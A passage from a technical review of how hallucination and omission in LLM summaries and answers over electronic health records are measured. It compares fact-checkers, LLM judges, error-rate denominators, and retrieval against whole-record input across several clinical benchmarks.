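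| Implication | A diagnosis without its expected treatment | Cellulitis with no mention of an antibiotic |
| Presence | An important entry that the summary leaves out | The penicillin allergy |

The last check covers omissions, which VeriFact does not. A doctor can also see exactly which rule a claim broke, whereas an LLM judge's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

The method still depends on picking the right fact to compare. Zeba and colleagues' numerical rule requires the two facts to share an entity and an attribute, but not a time. If the summary had given the creatinine on 4 March as 1.1, the embedding search could have paired it with row 3, the result from the day before. The values would have agreed, and the previous day's normal result would have been accepted as the result for 4 March. The temporal check compares the order of events, so it might miss a single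 wrong date. Two clinicians who reviewed the four-part facts also listed missing times among the common faults.

Zeba and colleagues report that the checker recognised supported claims with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, based on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. It was worse at catching errors. Their results imply that about 944 of the claims were unsupported, of which the checker flagged 656 and missed 288, or three in ten. It also flagged about 500 supported claims, so only 57% of its flags were right. Its verdicts were correct for 79% of all claims, compared with the 75% that a checker would have scored by approving everything.

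The researchers also removed the checks one at a time and report that recall fell each time. This seems inconsistent with the procedure they describe. If a claim has to pass every check, removing one can't make a claim fail, so recall, the share of supported claims that pass, should stay the same or rise.

#### Searching a graph of the patient's record

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, return to an LLM judge but give it more organised evidence. Their software builds a graph for each patient from diagnosis codes, emergency stays, vital signs and other entries. The nodes are things like a drug or a test result, and the links show how they are related. For each sentence of a discharge summary, it fetches the 20 closest nodes and their neighbours. Qwen3-14B, an open model with extra training for this task, then grades the sentence:

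- E1: the record supports it explicitly.
- E2: the record supports it indirectly, as when long-term metformin suggests diabetes.
- E3: the record contains no support for it.
- E4: the record contradicts it.

Ye and colleagues treat E4 as the safety-critical grade. To test the checker, they had a program insert errors into real summaries, for example by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. In 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, the checker found 90.9% of the contradictions, with a precision of 76.5%. About one in four of the sentences it flagged as contradictions was therefore a false alarm, which a reviewer would have to search the record to rule out.

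The checker's precision would be lower on summaries with fewer errors. If 400 of every 1,000 test sentences contained a contradiction (the program rewrites 40% of sentences by default), the checker would find 364 of them and wrongly flag about 112 of the 600 correct sentences, or 19%. On 1,000 sentences with only 20 contradictions, which is closer to what a good model might produce, it would find 18 and raise about 183 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be right. Assuming a share other than 40% would change these figures, but precision would still fall as contradictions became rarer. With so many false alarms, reviewers may stop checking the flags.

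Inserted errors may also differ from the errors models make. Ye and colleagues ran the checker on 154 sentences that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, had written about 25 patients. It flagged 45 and classed 38 as invented facts. In the main test, it had identified invented facts less well than any other error type, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.11 out of 1. No independent doctors confirmed the flags, so the resulting hallucination rate of 29% is very uncertain.

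### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of the advantage of Ye and colleagues' checker seems to come from the model chosen as judge, although they credit the graph with much of the checker's success. They compare it with two simpler checkers that have no graph and use the commercial model Qwen3-Plus as the judge. Both found about 84% of the errors, but about half of their flags were false alarms. Adding the graph barely improved Qwen3-Plus's F1, which, counting grades E3 and E4 together, was 0.66 with the graph and 0.64 and 0.63 without. Qwen3-14B, using the same graph, scored 0.78 before its extra training and 0.82 afterwards.

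The result also shows how much a measured error rate can depend on the judge. Two studies that use different judges on identical summaries could report quite different rates, even if the judges were equally capable overall. The researchers regard Qwen3-Plus as the stronger model, but it was the worse judge by this measure because it flagged too much.

A judge may also not use all the information in its input. Chung and colleagues tried presenting the retrieved facts in three ways: sorted by relevance, in order of time with dates, and in order of time with hours before discharge. None was clearly better, which they took to suggest that the judge made little use of order or time. That would be a serious weakness in a check for timing errors.

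### Three error rates for the same summaries

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the error rate depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose two systems each write ten summaries, with 30 claims in each summary. System A writes six summaries with no errors, two with one error, one with two and one with eight. System B makes exactly one error in every summary.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
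| Summaries with any error | 40% | 100% |
| Errors per summary | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claims in error | 4.0% | 3.3% |

System A looks much better by the first measure and slightly worse by the other two. For the same ten summaries, a researcher could correctly report an error rate of 40% or 4%, depending on the measure.

An often-quoted result of the first kind comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 turn doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits into discharge summaries. Two doctors checked each summary and found at least one hallucination in 42% of them, an omission in 47% and an inaccuracy in 10%. Only 33% had no errors. The model dates from June 2023, so these figures are outdated. The study also tested only the summarising of notes and did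 not use structured data.

Many of the hallucinations either filled gaps in the notes or added advice. The gaps were left by software that removed identifying details, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled one with an invention, such as "headache". The added advice, such as when to return to the emergency department, was often appropriate. Excluding these two kinds of hallucination raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. GPT-4 also invented appointments with specialists, which is harder to excuse.

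The 42% seems far worse than the 1.47% that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites as the lowest rate of hallucinations in medical summaries. The lower figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which the same version of GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of general practice consultations. Doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in those notes.

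The average note had 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences works out to 0.42 hallucinations per note. If every hallucination had been in a different note, 42% of notes would have contained one, the same share as at UCSF. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. The 1.47% and 42% rates may therefore reflect similar performance, even though one is almost thirty times the other. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Asgari and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, some with prompts that worked badly.

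The third way of counting, the average number of errors per summary, appears in a later UCSF study also led by Williams. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 22 attending physicians compared discharge summaries by doctors and by language models for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which. Ye and colleagues report that the models' summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' 1.82. An average makes it easy to compare models with doctors, but it doesn't show whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated in a few summaries.

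### Severity and omissions

A simple count gives a trivial error the same weight as a wrong creatinine value. Asgari and colleagues therefore asked their reviewers to call an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

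The researchers then graded the possible consequences of the major errors on a five-step scale borrowed from the safety rules for medical devices. The scale combines the severity of the harm with the number of people affected, so an error that could kill one patient is "major" on this scale and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". A catastrophic error is unlikely in a single summary but could arise if a software fault changed units for every patient in a hospital.

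The UCSF researchers also scored harm. The low average mentioned earlier, from the journal version of their emergency study (Kornblith, 2025), was 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. Such grading is still unusual. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) have since adapted an engineering method that lists the ways a process can fail and ranks them by how critical they are.

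Omissions need a different denominator, because a missing statement isn't one of the claims in the text. Asgari and colleagues divided them by the number of sentences in the transcripts. GPT-4 left out something relevant from 1,712 of 49,590 sentences, or 3.45%. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, about 3.8 per note against 0.42, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate of 1.47%. The omission rate is low because transcripts are long and include sentences that nobody would want in a note.

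Only 17% of the omissions were major, and the researchers stress that hallucinations were much more likely to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for most of the major errors, with 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

The omission rate for a structured record would naturally be the share of relevant rows that a summary leaves out, but doctors differ about which rows are relevant. The reviewers at UCSF initially agreed on 91.9% of their decisions about omissions, compared with 95.8% of those about inaccuracies. Omissions still need to be counted, because a model can avoid false claims by writing less. A summary that gave only the patient's correct temperature would get a perfect score if only its claims were checked. In Chung and colleagues' study, the typical summary by Llama was 164 words long, compared with 334 for the typical one by a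 doctor.

Attempts to reduce errors can also increase them. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of atomic facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. They counted 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 when the model followed a structured prompt and wrote the note directly. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Splitting a text into atomic facts may still help someone check it.

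### When the evidence itself is incomplete

Every automatic checker described here compares a claim with what its search has found. If a summary of the invented patient states that the latest creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, and the search returns row 3 but not row 6, the checker accepts the claim because it agrees with the retrieved evidence. If the search covered only laboratory results and drugs, a checker that took the lack of an allergy in the retrieved rows as proof would also accept "no recorded drug allergies".

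A checker is most likely to miss false claims when it uses the same search as the model that wrote the summary. If 100 false claims each arose because the model's search missed a newer row, a checker with a separate search that finds such rows 70% of the time could catch about 70 of them. A checker that reuses the model's search would catch none, and the summaries would appear fully grounded.

Chung and colleagues' experiments show that some of the verdicts VeriFact gave with fewer facts were wrong just because the judge hadn't seen enough of the record. The team gave the judge 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts for each statement, and this number affected its agreement with the doctors more than any other setting they tried. As the number rose, many labels changed, more often than not to the doctors' answer. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle. It was also better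 when the search covered all of a patient's hospital stays and not only the latest one.

Missing evidence can also make true claims look false. Ye and colleagues describe a patient who received intravenous fluids for dehydration. The discharge instructions implied this treatment, but it wasn't listed separately among the procedures, so their checker flagged a correct sentence as unsupported. The doctors' summaries in the VeriFact study had the same problem on a larger scale. The doctors had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards that MIMIC-III doesn't include, so many of their statements had no support in the available notes, although they may well have been true.

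If the search missed a row that exists, researchers can discover this by labelling the relevant rows by hand and measuring how many the search returns. If nobody ever entered the row, comparing claims with the record won't reveal the gap, and someone has to ask the patient or the staff. A record can also contain a mistake that a doctor corrected in a later note. VeriFact treats every entry as true, so it may retrieve the uncorrected entry and accept a claim that repeats the mistake.

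Few studies run even the first of these tests. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 studies of retrieval in health care, covers systems that use guidelines and research papers as well as patient records. It found that 47 studies (30%) had tested the search separately from the final answer, and 22 (14%) had checked the evidence for individual claims or at a similar level of detail. LLM judges were used in 41 studies, and 15 of those reported any measure to control the judge's bias. Human reviewers were used in 94, but only 26 of those reported how well the reviewers agreed. For the other 68, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers would have disagreed about errors as often as the clinicians in the VeriFact study did.

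## Controlled comparisons of models with and without retrieval

To isolate the effect of retrieval on a model's errors, researchers have to keep the model, patients and questions the same and change only what the model receives. One preprint describes such an experiment with GPT-4o mini on 100 synthetic patients, whose data imitated health records, wearable devices, genetic tests and imaging reports. The researchers ran the model three times per patient in each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs per condition.

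| Condition | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| No retrieval (baseline) | 5.0% |
| Retrieval over raw clinical text | 43.6% |
| Structured data with tracked sources, single pass | 8.4% |
| Structured data with tracked sources, agent with a checking step | 21.1% |

The preprint concludes that retrieval increases hallucination. Its abstract also calls the 8.4% rate with structured data "a 40% relative reduction versus baseline", which can't be right because the baseline rate was 5.0%. The comparison seems to be reversed, since the baseline rate is 40% lower than the structured one. Structured data led to 81% fewer unsupported claims than raw text.

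The agent made more unsupported claims than the single pass, but it missed 4% of contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a certain drug, such as a penicillin allergy), the lowest share of the four systems. Clinicians also rated it the most useful. A hospital that chose a system by unsupported claims alone would reject the agent.

### What a model without the record can say

The 5.0% is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't state which patient data the baseline model received. If it received none, it may have kept to general advice, which contains few claims about the patient that could be wrong, and we could learn little about retrieval from the comparison. If it received the whole description of each patient, retrieval replaced a complete record with fragments, and the model may have guessed at the missing details. That would be a reason not to use retrieval on a record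 short enough for the model to read in full.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) put questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, to gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Four oncologists determined the answers from the patients' charts, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Given only the question, a date and a patient number, the model agreed with the experts 1.3% of the time overall and 0.1% of the time on the simplest questions, most of which had yes-or-no answers. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model was presumably declining to answer.

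With a single similarity search over the patient's record, agreement rose to 71.5%. This large gain is unsurprising, since a model can't be expected to know a patient's drug history without the record. A more useful comparison is between a model that receives selected parts of the record and one that receives all of it.

### Searching the record or reading all of it

Moll and colleagues made this comparison on 469 questions. The records came from a Munich hospital and combined prose documents with structured laboratory values. In the whole-record condition, software loaded documents and values into the model's input, newest first, until the input was full. A more elaborate search split each question into several queries, combined keyword and similarity search, and repeated the process until the model rated the evidence as sufficient. The agent planned its steps in advance and had separate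 tools for reports, laboratory values and standard risk scores. The table shows the percentage agreement with the experts for five open models.

| Model | Single search | Repeated search | Whole record | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.5 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 75.0 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 74.7 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
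| gpt-oss-20b | 67.9 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 77.4 |

gpt-oss-120b performed equally well with the repeated search and with the whole record. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) had compared retrieval with long input on three tasks with hospital patients. According to Moll and colleagues, that study also found equivalent performance when the model could take in 128,000 tokens.

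With gpt-oss-120b, the agent scored highest, but it also had an advantage unrelated to retrieval: a library of 41 written instructions that the other systems did not have. The instructions covered tasks such as working out a patient's treatment history. One rule was that a drug given outranks a drug planned, which is the distinction between 11:45 and 10:30 in the invented patient's record. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%, less than a point above the whole record. On the hardest questions it scored 53.3%, slightly below the whole record's 55.7%. The instructions therefore explain most of the agent's lead, and they might have helped the other systems too. With Qwen3-Next and gemma-4, the agent had no meaningful lead even with the library.

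The clearest weakness of the whole-record approach was with very long records. For the ten patients with the longest records, about 245,000 tokens or more, the whole-record condition scored 61.8% and the agent 75.3%. These patients' oldest documents no longer fit in the input, but a search can still reach them. Search may also help find the first time something happened. On 20 questions of this kind, such as the date of the first kidney failure, the repeated search scored 52% and the whole record 40%, although 20 questions are too few to be conclusive.

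When Moll and colleagues repeated the test on 89 questions about MIMIC-IV patients, only the agent kept its place in the ranking, although they report that the ranking held. The single search, the worst of the other three in Munich, was the best of them here at 79.2%, and the whole record was last at 74.1%. The differences among these three were small enough to be due to chance, so neither ranking is a good guide for another hospital.

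None of these scores is a count of hallucinations, because an answer can also disagree with the experts when the model missed something or judged the evidence differently. The senior haematologist reviewed the agent's 115 disagreements in one run and found that 50 were defensible answers or errors in the reference. Another 33, or 7% of all questions, were mistakes that could change a patient's treatment. In a sample of the agent's answers, the citations fully supported at least half of those that disagreed with the experts.

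#### Fewer tokens, similar omissions

A larger comparison used stronger models but gave them only notes. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital, and doctors checked them. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. In one condition, the model received as many of the patient's latest notes as would fit in its input. In another, it received 50 passages selected from the patient's notes by a similarity search. The main score was the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

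Similarity search matched or beat the latest notes while using 69% fewer tokens on average. The weakest model gained the most, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the earliest relevant fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, scores dropped by 0.16 on average with the latest notes but did not drop significantly with similarity search.

Retrieval helped partly because it gave the model less information to mix up. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked for the most recent bone marrow biopsy of a patient with a marrow disease, and it found the right report when given the selected passages. When given the latest notes instead, it contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed, even though the report was in its input. Hospital notes often repeat text copied from earlier notes, which makes it hard to tell when something happened. Rows in structured records are less prone to copying, so this benefit may be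 smaller for them.

Even the best combination of model and method left out about a quarter of the reference facts. Some omissions reflect different readings of the question. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted several valid readings of a question and scored each answer against the most favourable one, the average score rose by 0.12. Hallucinations were rare. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts the models gave. The other 0.8% was unsupported, compared with the 43.6% reported for GPT-4o mini with retrieval over raw text. The models, patients and checking methods differ, but the gap is so wide that the 43.6% looks like a poor guide to how retrieval affects current models.

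Cahoon and colleagues also tried an agent that searched the notes by keyword. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.08 lower with this agent than when given the latest notes. Agents don't always do better, and their performance depends heavily on their tools and instructions.

### The same history as text and as a table

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) come closer to testing rows. They took coded entries for 385 MIMIC-IV patients, such as laboratory values, drugs and diagnoses, and had a language model rewrite them as conversations between patient and clinician that kept the dates and values. They then gave several models the same history in eight forms and asked 6,271 questions. The table shows some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in percent.

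| What the model received | Laboratory value on a given date | Treatment | Trend across visits | Declined when the record had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Latest visit | 12 | 37 | 35 | 93 |
| Short summary | 36 | 45 | 34 | 74 |
| Five visits found by similarity search | 79 | 93 | 43 | 79 |
| Whole history as text | 84 | 95 | 47 | 75 |
| Table of entries by visit | 92 | 69 | 41 | 44 |

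Models were slightly worse at finding laboratory values with retrieval than with the whole history. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested did better with the table than with either. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, structured data also led to fewer errors than raw text. For looking up a single value, the format of the record seems to matter more than whether software searches it first.

With the table, Sonnet did much worse on treatments, perhaps because the table left out details that the conversations contained. It also gave answers to 56% of the questions that had no answer in the record, compared with 25% when it had the whole text. Sonnet may have treated the neat table as complete, though this is only a guess.

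How much the second drawback matters depends on what doctors ask. Sonnet missed 8% of the laboratory lookups with the table and 16% with the whole text. If every miss and every answer to an unanswerable question counts as one error, Sonnet makes fewer errors with the table only when less than about a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. Doctors often ask whether something has ever happened to a patient, so a share of one in five is plausible.

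The 20% in the top row of the table may be misleading. Without any history, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 1% of the treatment questions right. Guessing among the four options would have given about 25%, so Haiku must usually have refused to choose. Yet its score for declining unanswerable questions was 0%. The scoring software probably didn't recognise the way it phrased its refusals.

Models working from summaries did badly throughout. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues inserted sentences in which a doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had software condense the conversations. Models using the summary, or either of two systems that store extracted facts, recovered at most 5.3% of these links, because a search can't find facts that an earlier step discarded.

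*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) presents a similar comparison with four small open models, also on conversations derived from MIMIC-IV. Selecting relevant parts of the history generally gave more accurate answers. But a model that answered well when the evidence was present did not necessarily abstain when it was missing.

### Retrieval from records that already fit

Earlier evidence on using notes and rows together is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. In *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) had small open models write discharge summaries and daily treatment plans for intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The models received the patient's notes and measurements either directly or through a similarity search. Software turned rows into sentences such as "Hematocrit is 34.20%"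 and gave times relative to the previous entry ("12 minutes later").

For discharge summaries, the input covered the last 24 or 48 hours of the stay and averaged 500 or 1,940 tokens respectively, which all the models could read at once. The searches returned between 10 and 50 chunks, so many of the settings would have returned the entire 24-hour input. In those cases, the text given to the model with and without retrieval differed mainly in order and repetition. Differences in the output are therefore weak evidence about whether retrieval selects the right rows.

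The daily plans are a fairer test because their input grew to nearly 10,000 tokens by the fourth day. Kruse and colleagues scored the plans from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the doctor's. With the previous day's note included, retrieval raised Mistral's score from 26.1 to 29.5 and Qwen's from 20.7 to 25.4, but lowered Llama 3's from 33.2 to 22.1. Mistral could take in only about 4,000 tokens, fewer than the average input, so retrieval may have helped it just by making the text fit. ROUGE-L also doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a wrong creatinine value.

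The researchers report fewer hallucinations with retrieval in some cases, based on one emergency physician's review of ten pairs of discharge summaries. They describe the review as a source of impressions, not measurements. The physician also found that summaries written with and without retrieval kept diagnoses that doctors had since ruled out. An LLM judge scored discharge summaries slightly lower for accuracy with retrieval than without it (1.68 against 1.82), but higher for the daily plans (3.96 against 3.19).

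When Kruse and colleagues shuffled the measurements, the discharge summaries scored slightly better than when the measurements were in chronological order. They suggest this is because patients' conditions change little just before discharge. The models may instead not have been using the order at all, as Chung and colleagues suspected of their LLM judge.

### Predicting outcomes from rows alone

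In the most detailed experiment on purely structured records, Cao and colleagues tested prediction using EHRSHOT, a collection of coded entries on Stanford patients that often span decades. They asked models to predict whether a hospital stay would last at least seven days, whether the patient would return within 30 days, whether doctors would diagnose a heart attack within a year, and how severe the anaemia would be in the next blood test.

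Most patients don't have a heart attack, so a model that always predicts "no" can be right nearly every time. The researchers therefore report *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible outcome, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose 95 of 100 patients have no heart attack and a model predicts "no" for all of them. Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is about 97% for "no" and 0% for "yes", so its macro-F1 is about 49%.

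The simplest baseline gave the model the patient's latest 1,000 rows. Plain retrieval divided the record into chunks of 100 rows and supplied the ten most similar to a query such as "clinical factors and events associated with 30-day hospital readmission". A third baseline chose chunks at random. All three therefore supplied about the same number of rows. These are the macro-F1 scores with GPT-5:

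| Task | Latest rows | Plain retrieval | Random chunks | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 66.5 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Readmission | 44.4 | 43.4 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| Heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 47.2 | 76.3 |
| Anaemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 44.1 |

Plain retrieval was worse than the latest rows on three of the four tasks. The 20.4 for anaemia appears to be an error, since the four scores it should average give 25.5, but that is still below 28.4. On readmission and anaemia, retrieval did worse even than picking chunks at random. The query is so general that many rows match it about equally well, and it does not favour recent ones. It also targets risk factors and not signs of recovery. In one example, a woman had surgery for a weakened artery in her brain and went home the next day. Plain retrieval supplied mostly evidence of risk, and the model predicted a long stay.

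#### How the full method chooses rows

Cao and colleagues' own method shortlists 30 measurements by name, from which the language model picks the ten most relevant. The software then fetches the last five values of each. For the invented patient, the method could select creatinine and return both 1.1 and 1.9 in order.

For diagnoses, procedures and other entries in words, it combines similarity with a time score. If *a* is the number of days from an event to the moment of prediction, and *b* the number of days from the first entry in the record to the event, then:

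time score = max(e^(−*a*/180), e^(−*b*/3650))

total score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × time score

The first exponential favours recent events, and the second favours events near the start of the record, which may show how an illness began. The researchers call the result U-shaped and describe it as giving less weight to the middle of a patient's history. With their settings, the shape is lopsided. These are the time scores for a patient with ten years of records:

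| When the event happened | Time score |
|---|---|
| At the time of prediction | 1.00 |
| Six months earlier | 0.39 |
| One year earlier | 0.41 |
| Five years earlier | 0.61 |
| Ten years earlier, at the first entry | 1.00 |

The time score is lowest for events about six months before the prediction, and an event from five years ago scores higher than one from last spring. This would keep an old penicillin reaction in view but could lower the rank of a drug the patient started six months ago. Time makes up only a quarter of the total score, so a strong match in meaning can outweigh it. Cao and colleagues say their results don't depend much on the exact settings.

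The search then runs for up to three rounds. After each round, the model decides whether it has enough evidence and, if not, writes a new query for one missing aspect. The model does this twice, once for evidence that the outcome will happen and once for evidence that it won't. It then makes the best case for each side and compares them. For the woman with the weakened artery, the second search found that she had quickly regained full consciousness and that her blood pressure was stable, and the model correctly predicted a short stay.

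Removing these parts one at a time lowered the anaemia score by 5.5 points for the two-sided evidence, 4.0 for the special handling of numbers and time, and 2.6 for the repeated search.

#### Two reasons for caution

Some of the full method's lead may come from its instructions. The printed prompt for its final step includes advice on each task, while the baselines' prompt has none. The model is told to lean towards "yes" on heart attacks when uncertain, and to answer "no" on readmission without strong evidence. Only the long-stay task has no such advice, and there the method beat the best baseline by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 to 16.5 points on the other three tasks. Four tasks are too few to prove that the advice made the difference, but a fair test would include it in every system's prompt.

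Cao and colleagues also claim that the gains hold for other language models. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 and for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, are identical to two decimal places for all six methods. Models this different would almost certainly not produce the same scores, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The evidence for the gains therefore comes from GPT-5 and at most one other model.

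These scores also don't measure hallucination, since a model can predict a readmission correctly while misquoting a blood result. But fetching rows because they resemble a query can be worse than taking the latest ones, and that finding carries over to factual questions.

### Guidelines, other patients and past mistakes

Much of retrieval's good reputation comes from material that is the same for every patient. Moll and colleagues note that earlier studies, including work on guidelines, showed that retrieval can reduce hallucination when the answer is in a single document. There are good reasons not to expect the same reduction when a model retrieves rows from a patient's record.

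A percentage reduction in errors means little without the error rate that remains, because error rates without retrieval differ. Training data usually includes a lot about common treatments, so a model may answer most guideline questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval then cuts its errors from 30 in 100 to 10, a reduction of two-thirds, the system is fairly reliable. In Moll and colleagues' study, the first similarity search cut the share of answers that disagreed with the experts by 71%, from 98.7% to 28.5%, which still left more than a quarter of the answers in disagreement.

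Guidelines are also easier to search than patient records. Similarity search is good at telling a passage on vancomycin doses in kidney disease from one on penicillin allergy, because they differ in topic and wording. It is much worse at telling one creatinine row from another. An expert can also check a guideline collection once for all patients, while each patient's record is new and changes by the hour.

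Missing information also means different things in guidelines and patient records. If a guideline doesn't mention a drug for cellulitis, that is some evidence against using it, but a patient may have had an antibiotic dose even if a search of the record's rows returns none.

Some systems retrieve other patients' cases, which can suggest what usually happens but can't support a statement about this patient. If eight of ten similar patients with cellulitis received cefazolin, a model might write that the invented patient received it too. That claim would be a hallucination, even though it would look plausible and have a retrieved source. Systems can also retrieve examples of a model's past mistakes. A stored case in which a model mistook an order for a dose could help it avoid answering 10:30, but the model would still need row 5 to answer 11:45.

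## Question-answering tests on patient databases

In the myeloma study, four oncologists had to work out the right answers from the charts, and they got some wrong. A correct database query can answer a question such as "When was patient 17's last creatinine test?" without an oncologist, and it lists the rows behind the answer. When a model gets the question wrong, researchers can check whether it misread the right rows or never had them.

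Some questions have no answer in the rows, and the right response then depends on why:

| Question about the invented patient | What the database holds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| When did the patient first receive vancomycin? | Row 5 | 11:45 on 3 March |
| What was the last potassium result? | Laboratory results, but no potassium | None recorded |
| How much did the stay cost? | No costs for any patient | Decline to answer |

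"None recorded" is a valid answer and often a useful one. But a model may also give this answer when its search fails, and if the row is in the database, the answer is a false absence.

### FHIR-AgentBench

FHIR-AgentBench, which Lee and colleagues published in September 2025, has 2,931 questions about individual patients in MIMIC-IV. The questions come from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues describe in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024). Each question came with an SQL query, which the FHIR-AgentBench researchers adapted to the original hospital tables and ran to get the answer. They then ran a second version of each query that returned every row the answer depended on, and matched those rows to FHIR resources.

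Four-fifths of the questions depend on at most two of the patient's roughly 9,000 resources. The rest depend on about 70 on average, and one depends on 2,257. An agent can't tell from a question's wording which kind it is.

Each attempt gets precision and recall scores, both measured against those resources, and a score of 1 or 0 for whether the final answer matches the true one. If an agent fetched all seven rows of the invented record to find the first vancomycin dose, its recall would be 1 and its precision 1/7, or 0.14. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether answers matched and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 500 samples.

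Lee and colleagues tested five designs. The single-step agents could make only one retrieval call, while the multi-step agents could look at what came back and try again. The "fixed tool" returns every resource of one type for one patient. These are the results with o4-mini as the agent, in percent:

| Design | Precision | Recall | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, model writes a FHIR query string | 46 | 43 | 25 |
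| Single-step, fixed tool | 41 | 58 | 22 |
| Single-step, fixed tool and code | 41 | 58 | 33 |
| Multi-step, fixed tool | 33 | 71 | 20 |
| Multi-step, fixed tool and code | 35 | 68 | 50 |

Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with the last design, so the choice of design mattered more than the choice of model.

The retrieval scores look better than they should. For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is empty, so there is nothing to fetch. Under the stated rule, an agent that fetches anything for such a question gets a precision of 0, and the question doesn't count towards recall. But the published breakdown gives all five designs perfect precision and recall on these questions, and the fixed tool must often have fetched something. Without these questions, recall would be about 60% for the multi-step agents and 45% for the single-step agents with the fixed tool.

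### Why code raised correctness from 20% to 50%

Code made almost no difference to what the multi-step agent fetched. It changed what the agent could do with the results, as the breakdown by type of question shows (percent correct):

| What the answer depends on | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, including laboratory results | 1 | 37 |
| Drug orders | 5 | 14 |
| Hospital visits | 89 | 79 |
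| Procedures | 92 | 81 |
| Nothing (the correct answer is empty) | 9 | 74 |

Each record is about 3 million tokens long, or roughly 330 tokens per resource. Lee and colleagues limited every model's input to 32,000 tokens, enough for about a hundred resources, but a patient can have thousands of measurements. Without code, the model has to find the right measurement by reading. The tool fetched the right measurements for about 61% of these questions, but the model answered fewer than 1% correctly, probably because most of what the tool returned didn't fit into its input.

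When the model writes code, the resources stay in a separate workspace and the model receives only what its program prints. A line of Python can sort 5,000 measurements by time as easily as five. Visits and procedures are usually few enough to read directly, and on questions about them, using code made the results slightly worse overall. Some programs crashed or contained faulty logic.

The empty questions account for about half of the overall 30-point gain. They make up 24% of the test, and correctness on them rose by 65 points, which adds nearly 16 points to the total. Most of the rest came from measurements.

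Drug orders remained difficult even with code. The drug's name is often in a separate resource that isn't linked to the patient, so the agent has to look up that resource using the reference in the order.

### How a failed search becomes a false absence

Lee and colleagues print six examples of errors, and in four of them the agent missed something that was in the record.

An ostomy is a surgical opening that drains the bowel or bladder into a bag, and nurses record the output. One question was how many times a patient had produced ostomy output since 3 December. The agent treated this as a procedure, fetched all 98 of the patient's procedures and wrote code to pick out those named "Ostomy (output)". It found none and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, which the agent missed because the hospital stores ostomy output among the measurements.

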